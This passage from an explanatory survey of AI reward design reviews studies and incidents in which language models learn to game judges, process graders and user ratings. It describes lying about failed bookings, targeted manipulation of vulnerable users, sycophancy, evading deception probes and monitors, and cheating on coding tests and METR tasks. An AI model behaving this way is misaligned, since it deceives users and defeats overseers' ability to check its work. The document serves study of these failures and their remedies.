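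Judges can also get worse as the models they judge get better. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The researchers did not train any model against the judge, so the drop came from more convincing mistakes, not deliberate exploitation. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests because they tend to make the same mistakes. According to another study in the survey, a panel of nine frontier models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

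A rubric makes the judge's task more specific, but the judge can still misapply the criteria, and the criteria themselves may be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two faults. With a weak judge and medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. Even so, judges without access to the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to satisfy the criteria while its answers got worse overall. A better judge can't fix this, because the fault is in the criteria.

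Other remedies in the survey each address one fault or the other. Models trained with rubrics that drew on reference answers scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without those answers. Wang and colleagues planted eight biases in judges to see which ones models would learn to exploit during training. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. An auditing agent that did not know about the biases flagged all six affected runs, which is encouraging, though it had few cases to examine.

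Researchers can recognise exploitation only if they have a better standard to compare with. Liu and colleagues trained models against judges that reason before giving a verdict. These judges seemed more robust than simpler ones, but the models learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge that served as the gold standard, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. This casts some doubt on every experiment that uses one model to measure how much training has exploited another.

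### Grading each step

Process reward models grade each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, which is meant to catch bad reasoning that reaches a plausible conclusion. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested open models of this kind from the Skywork and Qwen families. Rewording a solution barely changed its score, which is the desired behavior. But removing the question lowered the average score by only 0.07 for one model and 0.20 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though nobody can tell whether a solution is right without knowing the problem.

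The researchers then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using only the process scores as reward. With the Skywork model as grader, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

To see what the Skywork grader was rewarding, they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording reduced it to 0.472. They attribute this drop of 0.169, which is 43% of the gain, to style. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it didn't reflect correct answers.

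The Qwen grader failed because it scored each solution by its worst step, so further steps could lower the reward but never raise it. The language model learned to write one harmless opening sentence and stop, much as a driving reward with the same fault makes a car stay parked.

The Qwen grader had looked safer in an earlier test, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised the smallest Skywork model's score from 0.24 to 0.95 but could not raise the Qwen model's score at all. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a grader will resist exploitation during reinforcement learning, and Tiwari and colleagues recommend a trial run of training before relying on such a grader.

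The problems were far too hard for such a small model, which could get almost no reward by actually solving them. The near-total failure is therefore weak evidence about easier tasks, though Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a similar result on school mathematics. When Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model as the whole reward, accuracy fell from 71% to 31%. They avoided the problem by checking final answers first and using the process scores only when every attempt in a group had failed. A simple verifier gives the model nothing to learn from in those groups, so the weaker process scores do not displace a better signal.

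### Ratings from simulated users

A company can skip the reward model and train directly on its users' ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In most settings, a copy of the original model played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. In one setting, GPT-4o-mini did this instead. After each round, the algorithm made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

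Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but its booking tool failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users who planned, for example, to return to drug use rewarded the assistant for encouraging them.

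Few real users would respond like that, so the researchers reduced the share of such users to 2%. The assistant learned to recognise them from their background information, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from these users and −1 from the rest, while honest advice earns 0 from these users and +1 from the rest.

| Policy | Average reward |
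|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | −0.96 |
| Encouragement only for the 2% | 1.00 |

The earlier calculation about lying applies here, with user types in place of weak and strong checks. The result also bears on the objection that training might produce a simple honest rule rather than one with a rare exception. Here the exception applied to one user in fifty and added very little reward, yet the model learned it. Many of the profiles described these users as gullible, which made them easy to recognise, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that description.

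The remedies had limited success. Even when ordinary safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, although the model's scores on standard safety tests improved. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the assistant switched from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them, which the filter detected less reliably. Tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the damage, and they detected none when 2% of users were affected.

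The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback but doesn't measure how common that feedback is. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that the concern extends beyond simulations. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't tailor them to a vulnerable person, as it could with users. In that respect, a reward model trained on anonymous comparisons is safer than direct ratings from users.

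### Sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model learned from the winning message. In the version shown here, it also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of both messages. GPT-4o checked the messages for claims that the source material did not support.

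| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
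| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model added that the case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Populist language also became more common in campaign statements, as did encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts.

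The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from a simpler training method and the second from the one in the table. For Llama trained with the simpler method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. Qwen's rise in deceptive marketing is also small in absolute terms, at about four extra deceptive pitches if it wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products. The change in its social media posts, from about 17 to 48 in a thousand, is much harder to attribute to chance.

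In a separate check, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated win rate. The share of Llama's pitches that GPT-4o identified as deceptive rose by only 0.3 percentage points while its win rate rose by 5.9, so deception that GPT-4o could detect can't account for most of the gain. Deception looks more like a by-product of learning to persuade. A penalty for false claims might therefore reduce sales only slightly, though it would miss any false claims that nobody can detect.

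### Accurate measurements and poor rewards

These failures happened without measurement error, since the audience did prefer the winning pitches and the users did give a thumbs up. Training on votes or ratings can therefore make a model deceptive even if the designer counts them perfectly.

One reason is that an outcome can leave out what the user cares about. If buyers can't check what a watch case is made of, the actual material doesn't affect which pitch they choose. Silver and Sutton, who prefer measured consequences to expert opinion, could fairly reply that nobody in this experiment bought or used anything, since the simulated customers only chose between pitches. A reward based on returns and complaints would have penalized some of the false claims, but not the ones that buyers never discovered.

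Such consequences take time to appear. A traveller whose booking failed may be pleased with an assistant that says it succeeded, until they reach the airport. If the reward is their rating at the end of the conversation, the lie earns more than the truth. Collecting the rating after the trip corrects this, as Byrnes suggests with his reward button, but it makes learning slower and noisier. Suppose a better way of teaching Spanish raises the share of learners who pass an exam from 60% to 65%. By the usual statistical formula, a designer would need about 1,500 learners on each method to detect the difference reliably, and would have to wait a term for the results.

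Waiting for a later response also doesn't help if the agent can change the person giving it. In one setting that Williams and colleagues built, an assistant advised users who were considering something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the assistant learned to play down the risks. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, but it isolates the problem well. The later ratings were honest reports from people the assistant had already influenced, so waiting longer or measuring more precisely would only have made the reward for influencing them more reliable.

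### Ranking the checks

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank the checks researchers use on the claims of AI scientists. They ask whether passing a check means the claim is true, and whether an agent could pass it without being right.

| Tier | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| II | Executable tests | Coding |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories |
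| IV | Grounding in cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | Learned or proxy rewards | Automated research loops |
| VI | Judgement of human experts | Work shared with people |
| VII | Agreement between agents, and logs | Teams of agents |
| VIII | A model's own judgement | Language models as judges |

The training experiments mostly agree with this order. Language-model judges accepted content-free answers that a proof checker or a unit test would reject. Ding and colleagues put a reasoning step in tier II if a program executes it but in tier V if a learned model scores it, and Tiwari and colleagues' results support that distinction.

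It is less clear that learned rewards should rank above human experts. A reward model that imitates people's choices learns their mistakes and adds its own, and an agent can test millions of answers against it. Ding and colleagues rank automatic checks higher partly because an agent can mislead a person. This concern is fair for a user whom the agent knows well, but weaker for an anonymous expert with time to investigate.

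Outcome rewards would fall in several places on this scale. A heart rate from a sensor resembles the measurements in an automated laboratory, such as the one Ding and colleagues describe, which makes thin films and measures how well they conduct. If the agent expects a film to conduct well and the measurement shows that it doesn't, the system discards it, and nothing the agent writes can change the reading. A star rating is a human judgement. A sale lies between the two, because sales can be counted exactly but the agent's words can influence the decision to buy.

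Physical checks also have gaps. The film's conductivity doesn't show whether the material will be useful, whether the result holds for recipes outside the range tested, or whether the agent's explanation is right. An instrument can also miss a fault it wasn't built to detect. These gaps resemble the omissions in a sales figure, but the agent can't widen them by persuasion. It would have to tamper with the equipment or find materials that happen to produce misleading readings.

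The ranking doesn't account for how many kinds of task each reward source can score, and the sources that are hardest to game tend to cover the fewest. A source in a high tier can also give a bad reward. For example, the puzzle verifier that accepted lists of trains was an executable check, which is a high-tier source.

Designers can combine checks from different tiers, but the model may end up learning mostly from the weaker one. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing its tests plus up to 1 point from a judge of clarity. Early in training, the tests separate good programs from bad. Once all eight attempts in a group pass, each gets the same point from the tests, and subtracting the group's average cancels it out. The remaining differences in reward all come from the judge, so from then on the model learns mainly to raise the judge's score, even though the tests still supply at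 least half of each program's total.

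## Experiments with rewards that read a model's internal states

The training experiments so far based rewards on what a model wrote or on how people responded to it. Byrnes's proposed sympathy drive also depends on what the agent is thinking. Researchers can build a rough version of this kind of reward for a language model because they can record the model's internal activity while it works.

### A penalty for a thought

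Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether a concept such as deception is present. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a way to find out what information a model stores, and researchers have since adapted them into safety monitors. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations.

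In the simplest kind of probe, h is the list of activations, and w and b are settings learned from labelled examples. The probe's output p and the resulting reward R are

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

R = r − λp

where r is the task reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a coding model earns 1 for passing its tests, and the probe gives 0.9 when the model cheats and 0.05 when it doesn't. If λ is 2, cheating earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, while an honest failure earns −0.1. If λ is 0.5, cheating earns 0.55 and beats an honest failure again. The penalty has to exceed 1/(0.9 − 0.05), or about 1.18, before failing honestly earns more than cheating. An honest success earns more than cheating at any positive λ.

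The parts correspond fairly closely to those of the social-drive circuit.

| Proposed social drive | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Learned world-model | Activations |
| Crude detectors for faces and voices | Labels from a trusted source |
| Predictor trained by those detectors | Probe |
| Gate that stops the predictor learning when nobody is present | Freezing the probe, or retraining it only on trusted cases |
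| Hardwired rule that issues the penalty | The formula for R |

Developers can freeze the probe's settings and still let it read the model they are training. This setup is the closest match to Byrnes's circuit, but training may change the model's activations until the frozen settings no longer fit them. Retraining the probe on trusted cases, such as conversations a person has checked, could keep it up to date.

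Developers can also keep a frozen copy of the original model, run it on the trained model's text, and apply the probe to the copy's activations. The probe's output is then more stable, but it depends only on the trained model's text, so the reward is still behaviorist by Byrnes's definition. The copy and its probe together are a kind of learned reward model.

### Lie detectors in preference training

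*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether using a lie detector in preference training can make a model more honest. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful response and a response that contradicts the facts. In one example, an entertainment app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. A finance chief asks the app's AI whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive response denies any incident.

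The experiment simulated cheap labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive ones, who prefer the truth. A probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the examples, flagged suspicious responses for the expensive labellers to review. A truthful response was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

If the detector caught a random fraction q of lies, lying would earn on average

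2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

This is below 1 whenever q is above a third, so a mediocre detector should have been enough, but it wasn't. Optimisation can teach a model to pass a detector without changing its behaviour, and the average detection rate then overstates how much protection the detector provides.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
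|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the model lied on most questions once the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of responses instead of the model's own attempts, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The gap suggests that exploration strongly affects how often the model lies, which is a problem because developers use GRPO partly for its ability to explore.

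Cundy and Gleave also reduced deception by strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. With a detection rate of about 70%, deception fell towards zero as the penalty rose. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. It can do more good here because Llama had already been trained to be honest, and staying close to the starting point preserves the effects of that training.

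Accepting false alarms on 1% of honest responses instead of 0.1% raised the detection rate from about 68%, which was too weak, to about 91%, which was probably good enough. An expensive labeller reviewed each flagged response, so the extra false alarms didn't penalize honesty and added only nine reviews per thousand honest responses.

The experiment tests rewarding thoughts indirectly, because the detector affected only the labels, and a separate reward model trained on those labels scored the text during GRPO. The detector also learned from Llama's activations as it processed lies written by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and recognising a false statement in text is easier than recognising an agent's plan to make one.

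Cundy and Gleave give other reasons for caution. The training and test examples came from the same dataset, whereas a deployed detector would have to classify unfamiliar lies. A more powerful reward model generally produced more deception at the same detection rate. Versions of Llama with one and three billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, so there is little basis for predicting what would happen in a much larger model.

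### Probes during reinforcement learning

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) added a penalty from a deception probe to RLVR. They used a coding environment in which models learn to hard-code the expected test results without being prompted to do so. This is a more realistic test than earlier work on training against detectors, which rewarded harmful output directly. Training could produce honest models only when both the probe penalty and the KL penalty were strong enough.

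They also found that a model's internal representations drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not the reward included a probe. A frozen probe can therefore become inaccurate even if training doesn't reward the model for evading it. This is a reason to retrain the probe on trusted cases, and a problem for any drive that relies on a fixed way of reading a mind that keeps learning.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared probes with language-model judges. According to the ICML abstract, the model was Qwen3-4B, and it could overwrite its tests in a coding environment, flatter the user in a medical one or invent facts in a biography one. They used what they learned from the coding environment to design monitors for the other two.

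The ICML abstract reports that these monitors cut reward hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The later version claims only that some of the interventions reduced it to its level before training. That is still a good result, since those interventions removed the reward hacking that training had added.

A monitor's accuracy before training did not guarantee success, just as a process reward model's resistance to one attack had not. Monitors that gave the training algorithm more information suppressed hacking more strongly but also failed more often. Including easier problems in training could also reduce hacking. This may be because, under the penalty, an honest success scores higher than cheating at any positive λ. Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing experiments similarly favoured honesty when honest attempts had a reasonable chance of working.

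In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used rewards from probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers. One pair of probes located factual claims and estimated which were false. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each suspect claim, and two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. All four probes learned from labels supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

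During training, the scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The reward multiplied their score by marks for legibility and relevance, so the model couldn't earn much with unreadable text that the probes happened to like. After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. That figure has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
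|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Retractions and corrections resolved false claims | 13 |
| Seeing those repairs made the rest of the answer more careful | 35 |

The full system also generated 32 repairs for each suspect claim and used the probes to help pick the best. A Gemma model not trained with the reward achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when it had the same monitoring and its repairs were left in the text. The 10 points are therefore the better measure of how much the reward changed the model's behavior without monitoring or repairs.

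The model lost little on other benchmarks. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine others changed by one point or less. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so the improvement didn't come just from making fewer claims.

The scoring probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. Of the four studies' results, this is the most encouraging for using readings of a model's internal states as rewards without making those readings less accurate. However, Prasad and colleagues caution that more optimisation might change this. The researchers also used Gemini both to supply the labels and to judge the results, so any consistent mistakes it made would have gone uncounted, although they audited its judgements by hand.

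Another of their comparisons supports the basic idea of a non-behaviorist reward. They asked the original Gemma to grade its own repairs in words and used the grades to choose the best of 256. Choosing with the probes instead yielded a successful repair nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that was missing from its written grades.

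### Reward or monitor

A developer who trains a model on a reading of its thoughts may lose that reading as a source of information. OpenAI has mostly chosen to protect this source. On 29 September 2026, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises in them against showing automated graders a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The chain of thought is text, not activations, but developers use it similarly, as evidence of what the model intends.

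OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommended against strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought, because models often state plainly in them that they plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* warns that this openness may be fragile even to changes in training data or scale. A grader that rewards innocent-looking reasoning would put that openness at greater risk.

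A developer who uses a monitor as a reward may no longer be able to tell from its alarms alone how much the model cheats. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. The monitor raises about 99 alarms. After the developer uses it as a reward, the alarms fall to between 14 and 15. Cheating may have dropped to 5 tasks while the monitor stayed as good as before. But the count would be about the same if cheating had dropped only to 50 tasks and the monitor now caught just 10% of it.

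Companies don't always manage to keep the two uses separate. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for recent models, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Limited exposure may therefore do little harm, although OpenAI's later advice is a sensible precaution.

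OpenAI also monitors activations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect activations at every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Such an evaluation needs cases where developers know by other means what the model did.

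A monitor that never affects the reward doesn't train the model to be more honest, so the internal penalty m in the earlier calculation about lying stays at zero. Developers can fix an environment after an alarm, but if they rerun training until the alarms stop, they also select for models that don't trigger the monitor, though far more weakly than an algorithm that updates the model thousands of times using the monitor's output.

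A compromise is to reward one reading and reserve another for monitoring. Cundy and Gleave recommend extra monitors that play no part in labelling. This helps more when the readings are more independent. Two probes trained on the same examples could easily share a blind spot, as panels of language-model judges do.

### Imperfect readings of thoughts

One of Byrnes's readers objected that his argument against behaviorist rewards also applies to rewards based on an imperfect reading of an agent's thoughts. The reader argued that an agent that learns to break rules when nobody can see could also learn to break them when the reading fails to detect this. Byrnes partly agreed and said his pessimism extends to some non-behaviorist rewards, such as curiosity.

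He replies more fully in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), where he sides with the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, who oppose training a model on the output of tools that reveal its thinking. He says the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, unless the tools someday become good enough to detect every bad thought. He makes an exception for agents built more like brains.

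His reason is that a brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. In his toy model, a thought is a pattern of active concepts b₁, …, bₙ, and desires are weights v that turn the pattern into a score:

V = Σ vᵢbᵢ

A reward that differs from the forecast by δ changes the desires in proportion to how active each concept was:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + αδbᵢ

The agent's beliefs b change only as it learns to predict what it will see and hear. A penalty for the thought of a suffering friend can make the agent dislike the plan that led to the thought, but can't directly make the thought harder to read. In an ordinary language model, however, the weights that reinforcement learning adjusts also produce the activations that the probe reads.

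Byrnes later added a correction saying that if the agent happens on a deceptive plan that the reading misses, and the plan leads to reward, the agent will become more likely to repeat it. The separation only prevents the reward from directly creating such a plan where none exists. He also accepts that desires affect beliefs indirectly, and that human social instincts are less reliably kind than they seem in theory. He calls the approach "not-obviously-doomed" and is open to the possibility that it can't work.

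The objection therefore still applies in a weaker form. Preventing the reward from directly changing the agent's beliefs protects the reading of those beliefs from one kind of damage, but the agent can still exploit what the reading misses. The contrast with language models may also be smaller than Byrnes suggests. Taufeeque and colleagues argue from theory that, in the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a probe penalty gives a model no direct incentive to change its representations. The drift they observed came from reinforcement learning in general, and a brain-like agent's beliefs would drift too, because it keeps learning about the world.

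Another reader suggested copying the brain's arrangement by letting rewards from probes update only the weights responsible for a language model's desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or whether developers could create them without making it less capable.

### Agents that learn from scratch

All these models had been trained on an enormous amount of human text before researchers attached a probe. They already represented ideas such as truth and deception, so Cundy and Gleave could train a good detector on about 3,000 examples. A brain-like AGI would start with no such ideas. Its developers would have to either fit a probe while the relevant concepts were still forming or wait and let the agent acquire its first desires without one.

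Developers of a brain-like AGI would also be unable to use the KL penalty at first, though it was one of the main conditions for honesty in these experiments. The AGI's earliest version would act almost at random, so staying close to it would preserve nothing useful. Developers could choose a later version as the reference, but they would need another way to know that it was honest.

Trusted cases would also be harder to find. The language models gave single answers that researchers could check against written facts or a web search. An agent that plans for months may intend to deceive someone long before it says anything false, and nobody could reliably label that intention at the time. There is no crude detector for such an intention, as there is for a face.

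A closer test of Byrnes's proposal would use a small agent that learns in a simulated world, with a world-model trained only by prediction and a separate value function trained by reward. Researchers could update the agent's probe only while another agent was in view, then check whether the probe still responded correctly after that agent had left and the world-model had kept changing. This would test the proposal's gate, which limits when the probe is updated. Experiments that use frozen probes on pretrained language models mostly leave out this gate.

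## What deployed and frontier systems have done

In an experiment, researchers can train copies of one model that differ only in their reward. But a product update usually changes several things at once, and outsiders learn about it mainly from what the company publishes. Reports on real systems therefore show what happens at scale but seldom isolate the reward as the cause.

### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

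On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt two days later and then restored the previous version.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update that made its model more sycophantic added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably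 made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a user announces a rash plan. The main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest reply's advantage is

0.3(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.3 − 0.8w

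An honest reply gets more reward than flattery while w is below 0.375. Raising w from 0 to 0.2 does no visible harm, but raising it again to 0.4 gives flattery the higher reward.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the ratings were the cause. That would require comparing versions of the update trained with and without the ratings, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a comparison.

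OpenAI explained more fully why it missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the new reward also used, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in that reward.

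In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it would help less if the model changed what users wanted, as the assistant did in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations.

### Training on live users

Most deployed models keep the same weights between releases, but the coding company Cursor has updated its model Composer as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The company trains on real sessions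 because it finds a user much harder to simulate than a computer.

In trials of Cursor's Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two measures closely resemble the responses that Cursor can reward, so they are better evidence that training achieved its goal than that the code improved.

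Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making an invalid request on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the model's chance of success is p. An honest attempt then earns 2p − 1 on average and a discarded one earns nothing, so an invalid request gives a higher reward when p is below 0.5. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

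A less obvious fault in the reward led Composer to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The driving rewards that favoured a parked car had the same fault. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. It couldn't just penalise all questions, because a question is often the right response to a vague request, so it changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

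Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object, which turns each hack into a bug report. This is a fair account of faults that users notice quickly. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, so a security hole that nobody finds for six months would earn the same reward as sound code.

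These two cases show the clearest link between a reward and a behaviour of any from deployed systems. In each, Cursor identified the rule that Composer exploited and changed it. But the company reports no parallel run with the old reward, and the evidence comes from the people who built the system.

### How hard it is to write good tests

A verifier's scores don't depend on users' moods, but someone has to write the verifier. OpenAI's audits of two well-known coding benchmarks give some idea of how hard that is. In both benchmarks, the model gets a description of a problem that a past change to an open-source program addressed, and hidden tests check its solution.

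SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired version of an earlier benchmark. OpenAI had paid for three experts to review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports on a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

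| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems reviewed in depth | 138 | 286 |
| Problems found to be flawed | 59.4% of those reviewed | 200 (AI agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI reviewed only the problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, and found that 59.4% of them were flawed. Those flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the full set.

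The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified was tests that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution, which affected 35.5% of the reviewed problems. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which was not named in the problem description. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description. In one of these, the description covered a single bug while the tests covered three.

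Faults like these could do more harm in training than the false negatives in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where the models could find other correct answers that the verifier accepted. If a test requires a name that the model cannot infer, the model can pass only by guessing the name, remembering it or finding the hidden test. OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 had used memory. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to a parameter that the problem hadn't mentioned, which it associated with a later version of the software.

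The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find tests that accept bad solutions, because such tests make problems easier to pass and OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed. On SWE-bench Pro, engineers identified tests that let incomplete solutions through as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the figure from the AI-assisted review was 4.1%.

The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, but even by the lower count of flaws, at most 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so at least 9% of the passes came from flawed tasks. Some of those solutions may have been correct, but we can't tell how many from the score alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

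These audits measured faults in tests, but not how training on those tests affects models. The tests came from open-source projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change, so a company that wrote tests specifically for training might do better. It would need a less laborious way to check them, though. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 suspect SWE-bench Pro tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews on one benchmark. OpenAI thinks AI agents can now do much of this work, and the agents' conclusions overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of cases.

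### Cheating under examination

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that it could not get a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

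| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

An automatic reward based only on passing would count the cheating as success. On these tasks, counting it that way raises the estimate by a factor of more than 20. A few long tasks heavily influence the result, so the factor doesn't measure how often the model cheats, but it does show how much a score can depend on someone recognising the cheating.

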